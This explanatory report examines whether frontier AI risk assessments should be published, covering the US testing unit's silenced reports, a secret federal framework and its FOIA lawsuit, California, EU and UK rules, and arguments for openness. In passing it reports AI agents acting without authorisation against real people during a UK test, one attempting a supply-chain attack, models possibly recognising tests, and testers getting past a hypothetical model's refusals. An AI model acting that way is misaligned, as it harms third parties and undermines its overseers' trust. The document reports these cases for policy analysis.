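# Publishing or Withholding Assessments of Frontier AI Risk

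## What an AI risk assessment contains and who might read it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk assessment of a frontier model is a reasoned judgment, with supporting evidence, of how likely the model is to cause or enable severe harm. AI companies write these assessments for their own models, and a few governments have testing units that write them too. Whoever writes an assessment has to decide how much of it other people may read.

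The US government faced that decision in June 2026, when officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources for this account. The Journal linked the order to growing concern that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Later that month, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House in a letter to let the unit publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers. In November the unit, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was still not publishing, according to ABC News'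 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The officials and the senator both wanted the government to test the models, but they disagreed about who should see the results. How strong each side's case is depends a good deal on what the written results contain.

### The parts of an assessment

An assessment starts from a threat scenario (or "threat model"), a specific path by which an AI model could lead to severe harm. For example, a person with an undergraduate science degree might use a model to make a known biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. The three most common scenarios were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.

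Capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, come next. In biology, testers may give the model long questions and compare its answers with experts' answers, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much further novices get with the model than without it. A score means little without a standard for what is alarming, so companies set thresholds in advance. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR reproduces, if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools.

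The assessment then covers safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, monitoring, and security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run without any filter). A very capable model behind strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker model with none, so a capability evaluation is only one input to a risk assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards in each scenario, followed by an overall judgment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks.

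The last parts, the remaining uncertainty and the conclusion, rely on argument more than measurement. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It bases its case on eight claims, many of which express likelihood in words. For example, it rates strong covert capabilities as "unlikely" and severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". It then lists ways the case could fail, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, or that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

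Another expert can read the same evidence and reach a different conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Harmless and sensitive content in one report

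Suppose that a company tests an imaginary model, Heron, for its ability to attack water plants, and that the assessment includes this passage:

> Heron took control of 7 of 20 simulated water plants without human help. In four of them it used a flaw in a widely sold valve controller, which the manufacturer has not yet patched. Heron normally refuses such requests, but our testers got past the refusals with the wording in Annex B. We have since added a filter, trained by the method in Annex C, which stopped 98% of further attempts. We judge with moderate confidence that the risk of a serious attack with Heron's help is low.

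The final judgment and the confidence level give nobody a new ability, and the company could publish them anywhere. The valve flaw is dangerous now but will be nearly harmless once the manufacturer has released a patch and the plants have installed it. The wording in Annex B is a working method for misusing Heron, and it may work on other companies' models. Annex C is a trade secret that would help a competitor and might help somebody trying to beat the filter. The count of 7 in 20 is harder to classify, because it doesn't describe a technique but an attacker would learn from it that Heron is worth trying.

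An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and the usual remedy is redaction, the removal of passages before publication. In the Heron passage, though, the sensitive parts are also the evidence. Without the flaw, the wording and the filter, the reader has little to test the verdict of "low" against. Anthropic calls such a report "significantly redacted", meaning that somebody with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

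Anthropic lists four grounds for redaction: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The company says it will disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason, though often a very general one. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 gave two grounds, misuse and commercial sensitivity. Readers often cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company's lead over competitors. Redactions can also be large. The contents page in the first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, from February 2026, marks a whole appendix as redacted, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version with five passages that the public one lacks.

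### Four kinds of document

People call several different documents "the safety report". One is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will measure severe risks and what it will do about them. It consists of promises and procedures and contains no findings about any particular model. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds and nine gave conditions under which the company would halt a planned deployment. Frameworks also change. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May, and its framework reached its ninth version in July 2026, so anyone checking the company's conduct against the framework has to know which version applied at the time.

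A system card is a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe how the model was tested and what safeguards it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says developers commonly use system cards to publish the results of pre-release tests, along with basic facts about the model's training and limits. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying. For models past the "High" threshold, OpenAI also commits to publish information about safeguards. The same clause lets the company redact or summarise these disclosures, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

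A system card is tied to a release, which leaves a gap because companies use some of their most capable models internally, to automate AI research, before or without selling them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that these uses face limited outside oversight. They set out what a company should disclose about such models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, partly in public documents and partly in private reports to regulators.

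A risk report is a company's periodic argument about the total risk its models pose with its safeguards in place. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Its reports also cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Unlike a system card, which can end with the test results, a risk report must include a conclusion about what those results mean for overall risk.

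The fourth kind is a government's own assessment, written by people who neither built nor sell the model. Senator Budd's office pointed to CAISI's published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which compared Chinese and American capabilities and described security weaknesses. CAISI also worked with the British government's model-testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), on a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that the model's guardrails did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna (2026). These are closer to capability evaluations than to full risk assessments. A government can test foreign models, which a company's risk report does not cover, and can use classified knowledge that no company has.

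### The readers

Members of the public mostly learn about these documents from journalists. When Anthropic published its August 2026 report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* led with that lapse, which had lasted eleven months. Most other coverage led with the company's worsened rating for misalignment. Citizens can use such news to judge the company or press politicians, but it may also simply frighten them. Customers such as hospitals and banks can respond more directly, by choosing a different model or adding their own controls to the one they use.

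Legislators can use an assessment to write laws and to question the executive. Khanna cited the Kimi K3 evaluation in a letter in which he asked why CAISI could no longer publish. Regulators can check an assessment against the rules and, where the law allows, demand information that the public version leaves out.

Rival companies may copy a safeguard or avoid a mistake, which is good for everyone, but they may also copy a training method. A rival state can estimate how far ahead another country's laboratories are and decide whose model weights are worth stealing. Criminals or terrorists planning an attack would turn first to Annex B and the valve flaw.

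*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes which readers should receive which kinds of information. Details of development and training go only to government. Information about risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. The general public receives neither. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a technique for aligning a model with its developer's intentions is both a safeguard and a capability. The sorting is awkward in biology, where evaluations of a model's general laboratory knowledge go to government alone, while test results on whether it can explain how to synthesise a pandemic pathogen go to the wider group. A ranking by danger would probably reverse these, but the scheme sorts partly by commercial sensitivity.

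Graded disclosure means giving different readers different amounts of an assessment. It often relies on an external reviewer that reads the unredacted or nearly unredacted version and publishes its own opinion, as METR did for Anthropic.

### Rules, outcomes and findings

An author could publish or withhold three parts of an AI risk assessment separately, but people arguing about whether to publish "the assessment" tend to conflate them. The rules cover the thresholds, the general methods, and who decides. The outcome is that a given model was assessed and how the assessment ended. The technical findings include scores, transcripts, and the methods that worked.

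The US government has withheld testing rules as well as results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. The Journal gave the fear of helping attackers as the background to the CAISI pause, but that fear is a weaker reason for withholding rules than results, because stating who tests which models, and against what threshold, doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack. The test questions are an exception, because a developer who had them could train a model to pass, but a government can withhold the questions and still publish its rules.

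A company can publish an outcome without the findings behind it. US intelligence agencies sometimes do this with a National Intelligence Estimate, their coordinated and normally classified judgment on one question. The part they most often declassify is the key judgments, the short summary of conclusions at the front. If a company instead publishes a finding without the rules, readers can't tell whether 7 plants out of 20 is alarming, because they don't know what number the company had decided in advance to worry about.

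ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a US agency crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison works well for AI except for certain findings that, unlike crash data, could help someone cause harm. The wording in Annex B, for example, would help somebody misuse Heron.

Seven considerations affect what to publish, and each applies more to some parts of an assessment than to others. For example, hazard comes mainly from the findings, while much of legitimacy depends on the rules and outcomes.

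- Legitimacy: people who bear a risk have a claim to know about it and to a say in whether to accept it.
- Accountability: outsiders can hold a company or an agency to its promises only if they can see what it did, which is part of the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend.
- Preparedness: software makers, hospitals and emergency planners cannot get ready for a danger nobody has told them about.
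- Hazard: some true and accurate sentences would help a reader do harm.
- Panic: alarming findings might push people into reactions that do damage of their own.
- Signals to rivals: competitors and foreign governments may learn how far ahead a developer is, and how it got there.
- Candour: authors who expect a public audience may soften what they write, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously at all.

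## What the law and official practice require to be published or kept secret

The main laws on frontier AI in the United States and the European Union do not require anyone to publish a full risk assessment. California and the EU require companies to write about severe risks and to publish some of what they write. The British government's testing body publishes many of its results. The US federal government has moved towards secrecy since June 2026, mostly because officials have chosen it rather than because a law requires it.

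### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their models before releasing them.

In the classified process, agencies test models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies, and must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official) and others. The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not provide for telling the public anything, and it is not entirely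 clear who judges what is appropriate. Senator Budd's office reads the order as giving that power to the NSA director too, which is a natural reading but not the only one.

The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A reason for secrecy is that a threshold defined by particular hacking tasks might show an adversary which attacks the NSA worries about most. But a company outside the process can't tell whether its next model would be covered, and nobody outside can tell whether the threshold is too high.

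Under the voluntary framework, a company could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", a selected group of early users that the government helps to choose. News reports often describe this incorrectly as 30 days before public release. The order also disclaims mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines covered models narrowly. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Withholding an assessment from the public doesn't remove that risk, because someone could still steal the government's copy.

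The order classifies the benchmarking of cyber capabilities but doesn't mention biological weapons. It doesn't forbid CAISI from publishing, or companies from publishing their own results.

### The halt at the federal testing unit

The reported instruction to CAISI went further than the order. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, according to Gizmodo's summary, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the unit to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Events since then have nevertheless been consistent with the report, and the pause has continued for months past the order's 60-day deadline.

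Despite the halt, in July the unit and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a Chinese model, on a US government website. Yet Khanna complained in August that the unit had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" under the administration's own AI Action Plan. Both the joint report and the missing findings concerned Chinese models, so a simple rule such as protecting American companies' secrets doesn't explain why only the report was published.

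Federal agencies had withheld AI test results before. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In August 2025, Wired described another case, involving the results of a red-teaming exercise that NIST helped organise at a security conference in Virginia in October 2024. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Over two days, a few dozen researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to do this, such as getting systems to leak personal data. They also found shortcomings in NIST's own guidance on how to test AI.

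NIST never published the report. Wired's sources said it was one of several AI documents the agency held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. That motive is political and unrelated to keeping information from attackers, but someone who knew only that the report existed could not have known why it was withheld. Withholding the report also kept its criticism of the guidance from the companies meant to use that guidance.

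Control over the testing unit has since moved closer to Cairncross, who reportedly helped to silence it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of the unit's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

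The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that the renamed unit, CAISSI, had no permanent leader by 8 November. Two former officials told the AP that staff had begun to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the new arrangement would let politicians alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought it might bring the unit more prominence and money. The unit's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's. Outsiders are unlikely to learn which prediction is right as long as the unit publishes nothing.

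### The unreleased framework and the lawsuit over it

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Policymakers had expected to read it because the order classified the benchmarking but not the framework. An official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

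*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through the document with officials the next day. The word "baffling" comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that companies that weren't invited, and allied governments, had to guess at the contents. In June, the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. Without the text, outsiders can't judge how voluntary the new arrangement is for companies that saw this happen.

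Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. On 1 September the nonprofit sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records and a "Vaughn index", which lists each withheld record and justifies withholding it.

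The first release, of 132 pages, came within two weeks. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, posted images of page after page of grey boxes. He learned almost nothing from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussion.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site that covers AI disputes, itemises the index:

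- The framework itself runs to seven pages and bears the date 31 July. For this the government cited three exemptions, numbers 1, 3 and 5.
- An earlier draft order on AI security, from 24 May and also seven pages long, is the record that the government cites on its legal authority. It withheld this under Exemption 5.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages of emails and one letter, told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government withheld them under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

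Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the executive order on classification recognises both the public's right to know about its government's activities and the need for secrecy. In this case, the government's letter said that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, or parts of the text were classified from the start. The rules also let an agency classify a document after someone requests it, under stricter conditions.

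Exemption 3 applies where another statute requires secrecy. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical information about cyber threats that companies share with the authorities. It isn't obvious why rules the government wrote itself would qualify.

Exemption 5 protects privileged material, and the government claimed privilege for legal advice, communications with the president, and deliberation inside the government. The draft order plausibly qualifies. The case for withholding the framework is weaker, at least under the deliberation privilege, because courts have long held that this privilege covers advice given before a decision, not rules the agency has adopted. The privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents, but officials had already gone through the framework with half a dozen or more companies.

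The government's best claim may be under Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. A company could reasonably object to its rivals reading its customer list. But that argument supports withholding only the names, not the seven pages of rules.

Even where an exemption applies, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The government said none of the 60 pages contained such a part. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed in early November, so they remain the government's own view of the law.

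### California, New York and Illinois

Because there is so little federal law, US states have written the country's disclosure rules for companies. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

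A large developer must publish two of the documents described earlier. One is its safety framework, which must explain the company's thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights and how it deals with risks from internal use. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The other is a transparency report, due when the company releases a new model. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. In practice, a company can include this report in its system card.

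SB 53 entitles the public only to a summary of the assessment, which the company writes. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company that redacts must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. In the imaginary Heron report, the company could probably remove the unpatched valve flaw and the wording in Annex B on grounds of public safety, and the filter training method in Annex C as a trade secret, but it would have to say which ground applied to each redaction. This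 is better than redacting without explanation, though readers would still have to trust the company's account.

Other information goes to the state in confidence. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts these submissions from California's public records act, but from 2027 the office is to publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents. The state therefore learns about models that the public may never have heard of, but SB 53 doesn't routinely give officials complete assessments either, only summaries.

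Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law more closely. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive information from developers.

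Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. Under the Californian model, only people who work for the company know whether the summary matches the full assessment, unless the company invites in an outsider. An auditor has to see evidence that the public can't, and so can check the match without publishing the dangerous parts. How much this helps depends on what the auditor may examine and how much of the auditor's conclusion others can read.

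### The European Union

The EU has providers send the full assessment to a regulator and treats publication as secondary. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act's duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

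A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must write a Model Report and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market, though in some circumstances it may deliver the full report slightly later. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include any available reports from independent evaluators and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The random choice prevents the company from selecting only flattering samples. For Heron, the AI Office could read some of the raw transcripts behind the figure of 7 plants out of 20.

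The AI Office is to receive the report without redactions, except those that a national security law requires. For example, if the NSA tells an American company how its model scored on the classified benchmarks, the company presumably can't share the score with the AI Office, which would have to judge the model's cyber risk without it.

Signatories to the code must publish a summarised version of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove passages that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They do not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. The company largely decides, at least initially, whether publication is necessary. A company that did not want to publish could argue that the AI Office has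 everything it needs, and the Commission would have to dispute that case by case.

California's rules therefore ensure that the public gets some document with every major release, but no official automatically reads the evidence behind it. Under the European rules, an official reads the evidence, but the public may receive nothing.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI shows that a government can test frontier models, work with its intelligence agencies and still publish. Its 2026 publications include evaluations of the cyber capabilities of named American models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Another post estimates that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October the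 institute published work on safeguards for biological AI models. The institute says it shares "many" of its tools and findings, so the public sees a selection and has no list of what is left out.

On 4 August, the day the White House took companies through its unpublished framework, the institute also disclosed that AI agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute attached a technical report and announced changes to its testing procedures. In October it published an account of its new security measures and a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a victim by tampering with software the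 victim trusts.

The incident involved the kind of capability that Executive Order 14409 treats as a matter for classified testing. When an ally such as Britain publishes results for the same companies' models, classifying the American results keeps less from an adversary. Classification may still be justified, since the NSA may use secret methods that UK AISI's tests lack.

British openness also depends on American cooperation, because most of the leading models come from US companies. The US government has reportedly asked to test new models before UK AISI sees them. This would not in itself stop the institute from publishing, but after a long delay it might publish its findings only once the public has begun using the model.

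### Who writes, who reads and what the public gets

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it in full | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US classified cyber benchmarks | Federal agencies, with the NSA director deciding which models are covered | Cleared officials; developers and researchers may receive assessments "as appropriate" | Nothing |
| US voluntary framework | White House and federal agencies | Officials and participating companies | Its title, date and length, through the lawsuit |
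| CAISSI model evaluations | CAISSI | Officials | Almost nothing since June 2026, apart from the joint report on Kimi K3 |
| Risk assessments under California's SB 53 | The company | The company; the state receives summaries on internal use | A framework and a summary for each new model, with redactions explained |
| EU Model Report | The company | The EU's AI Office | A summary, if publication is necessary to deal with the risk |
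| UK AISI evaluations | UK AISI | UK AISI and those it chooses to share them with | A selection of findings, including some on named models |

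## The case for publishing by default

People who favour publishing by default want each part of a risk assessment published unless someone makes a specific case for keeping that part secret. Most of the advocates discussed here say outright that some things should stay secret.

Publishing by default has support across American politics. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to release its secret testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A month later, Democrats were still pressing for answers (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The five advocates below include a libertarian think tank, a left-leaning one and a Republican senator. Together they make four independent arguments, which don't all support publishing the same things.

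### Legitimacy

Frontier models expose people to a risk of severe harm that most of them never agreed to. Anyone who imposes or permits such a risk owes the people exposed to it reasons, and they can't weigh reasons they haven't seen. If so, they are entitled to see at least the conclusion of an assessment and the main reasoning behind it.

Immanuel Kant gave an early version of this idea in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the principle behind it) is incompatible with publicity. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, the test is hypothetical: officials can pass it without publicising each action, as long as the principle could survive publicity. Police can openly defend the principle of surprise raids, even though announcing the date of a raid would defeat its purpose. An official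 may even refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, so long as the public can debate the grounds for such refusals and there is some procedure for checking the refusals.

Kant's standard permits an agency to hide the results of a hacking test if it can openly defend its policy of hiding such results. The standard might also permit secret rules. The White House has been open about keeping its framework from the public, and it could try to defend the principle that some rules reveal too much.

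John Rawls, a twentieth-century political philosopher, went further and wanted the rules of just institutions to be public, so that everyone taking part knows what the rules demand, knows that the others know it too, and can check whether others generally comply. A classified threshold for "covered" models fails this test, because a company that can't find out the threshold doesn't know what the rules demand of it. But Rawls had the basic principles of a whole society in mind, and it is a stretch to apply them to one agency's threshold. Philosophers also disagree about whether publicity matters in itself. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right that would be wrong in the open, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly quiet.

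Mokrosinska (2022) argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that even if national security makes secrecy necessary, as governments claim, necessity doesn't give them democratic authority to keep the secret, though events may later vindicate the decision. Citizens can't authorise a policy they don't know about, nor can they debate whether the danger is as great as officials believe or what they would give up to reduce it. Mokrosinska's example is the NSA surveillance programme that Edward Snowden leaked, which rested on assumptions about risk and privacy that reasonable citizens dispute.

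This seems the most persuasive form of the legitimacy argument for AI. Expertise in testing can help show that a model has, say, a small chance of enabling a catastrophe, but not that the chance is worth taking. People can debate that judgment if they know the threshold, the conclusion and the main reasons, none of which would help an attacker much.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to companies, since Kant and Rawls were writing about political power. Sissela Bok's book on the ethics of concealment, *Secrets* (1982), holds that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does, as quoted in Lee's teaching page *Bok*. Bok was more suspicious of secrecy in public life. Kirkus Reviews (1982) quotes Bok's warning that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse", but adds that Bok accepted limits to the public's right to know. On this view, a presumption in favour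 of publishing has to come from something about the secret-keeper, such as a government's public power. A company has no such power, so the presumption must rest on the risk that its product poses to outsiders. That risk is probably enough to justify the presumption for frontier developers, who themselves write about catastrophic harm to people who aren't their customers.

### Accountability

*Secrecy*, a 1997 report by a US government commission, described secrecy as a form of regulation. Unlike with other regulation, it said, the public can't know how much of it there is or what it contains. This makes mistakes and abuses of power by officials and companies hard to correct. The usual remedy is for an outsider to challenge a particular decision, but a developer, a court or a voter can do that only if they know what the decision was and what it was based on.

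De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, works this out in detail for the secret US framework. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release, and asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the review:

- What makes a model "covered"? De Mooy would classify some technical detail but publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the process by which the NSA director decides.
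- How long can a review last? There should be a maximum, after which the company may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it.
- Who gets early access? Roughly 100 organisations had it in August 2026, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.
- What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong? It should get a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and an appeal to another authority.
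- What will the public learn, and when? De Mooy's minimum is yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, unclassified summaries for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction with the reason for it.

De Mooy's precedent is export control. For decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds at which its export rules applied, while keeping its assessment methods classified. This shows that a government can run a security review with public rules and secret methods, but the precedent fits AI only loosely. A company can read a key length off its own product, but it has to run tests to find out how well a model hacks. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. The one number developers know that early is the computing power used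 in training. De Mooy concedes that this is a poor measure of danger, since better algorithms and small amounts of additional training can make a model more capable without pushing it over a computing threshold. A developer could use a published threshold to predict a review, but not its outcome.

Two think tanks that seldom agree both worry about favouritism. From the left, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the government secretly names the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner with early access to a new model just before an election. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The think tank allows that the government's action against Anthropic's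 Mythos model in June may have been legitimate, but complains that outsiders cannot tell.

The libertarian Cato Institute argues that people may suspect cronyism if the government clears a model in secret, and a political grudge if it blocks one. Honest officials therefore also have a reason to publish, to defend themselves against false accusations. Cato also asks whether a company would still be liable if it made a false safety claim, the government cleared the model anyway, and the model then did damage. A court could hardly answer that without knowing what the government had cleared.

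Cato also argues that secret testing defeats its own purpose, because the point of testing is to reassure the public. The argument resembles Kant's claim that policies which can succeed only through publicity are consistent with justice. But officials may test a model mainly to find out what it can do to a power grid and to warn the grid's operators before release. They could do this in secret. Cato's argument holds if the government also wants people to trust the results.

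Accountability doesn't always require much disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares how much outside evaluators working inside a company might publish. Publishing nothing protects sensitive material best and may make companies more willing to let evaluators in, but then the public can't hold anyone to account. Confirming only that a review took place gives some assurance. If the company also publishes what it plans to do about any problems the review found, outsiders can later check whether it did so, perhaps without knowing exactly what the problems were.

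### Error correction

Insiders miss things, partly because they share assumptions and partly because many of them hope to find that the model is safe. Outsiders miss different things, so if enough of them read an assessment, some will notice mistakes, which the author may then correct in time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument about the most advanced systems in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it, and expected the gap to widen for AGI. During that time, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and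 officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. Kokotajlo compared this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and a few of them did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expected similar disputes in an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

The essay proposes that companies publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they think they aren't endangering the public. They would keep it up to date and invite comments, and employees could criticise it publicly without the company's approval. Once models reached a certain level, companies would also publish how well their best internal models performed, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to them. The model weights would stay secret. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors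 would learn some things sooner, but expects 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to go into checking safety cases and studying the models.

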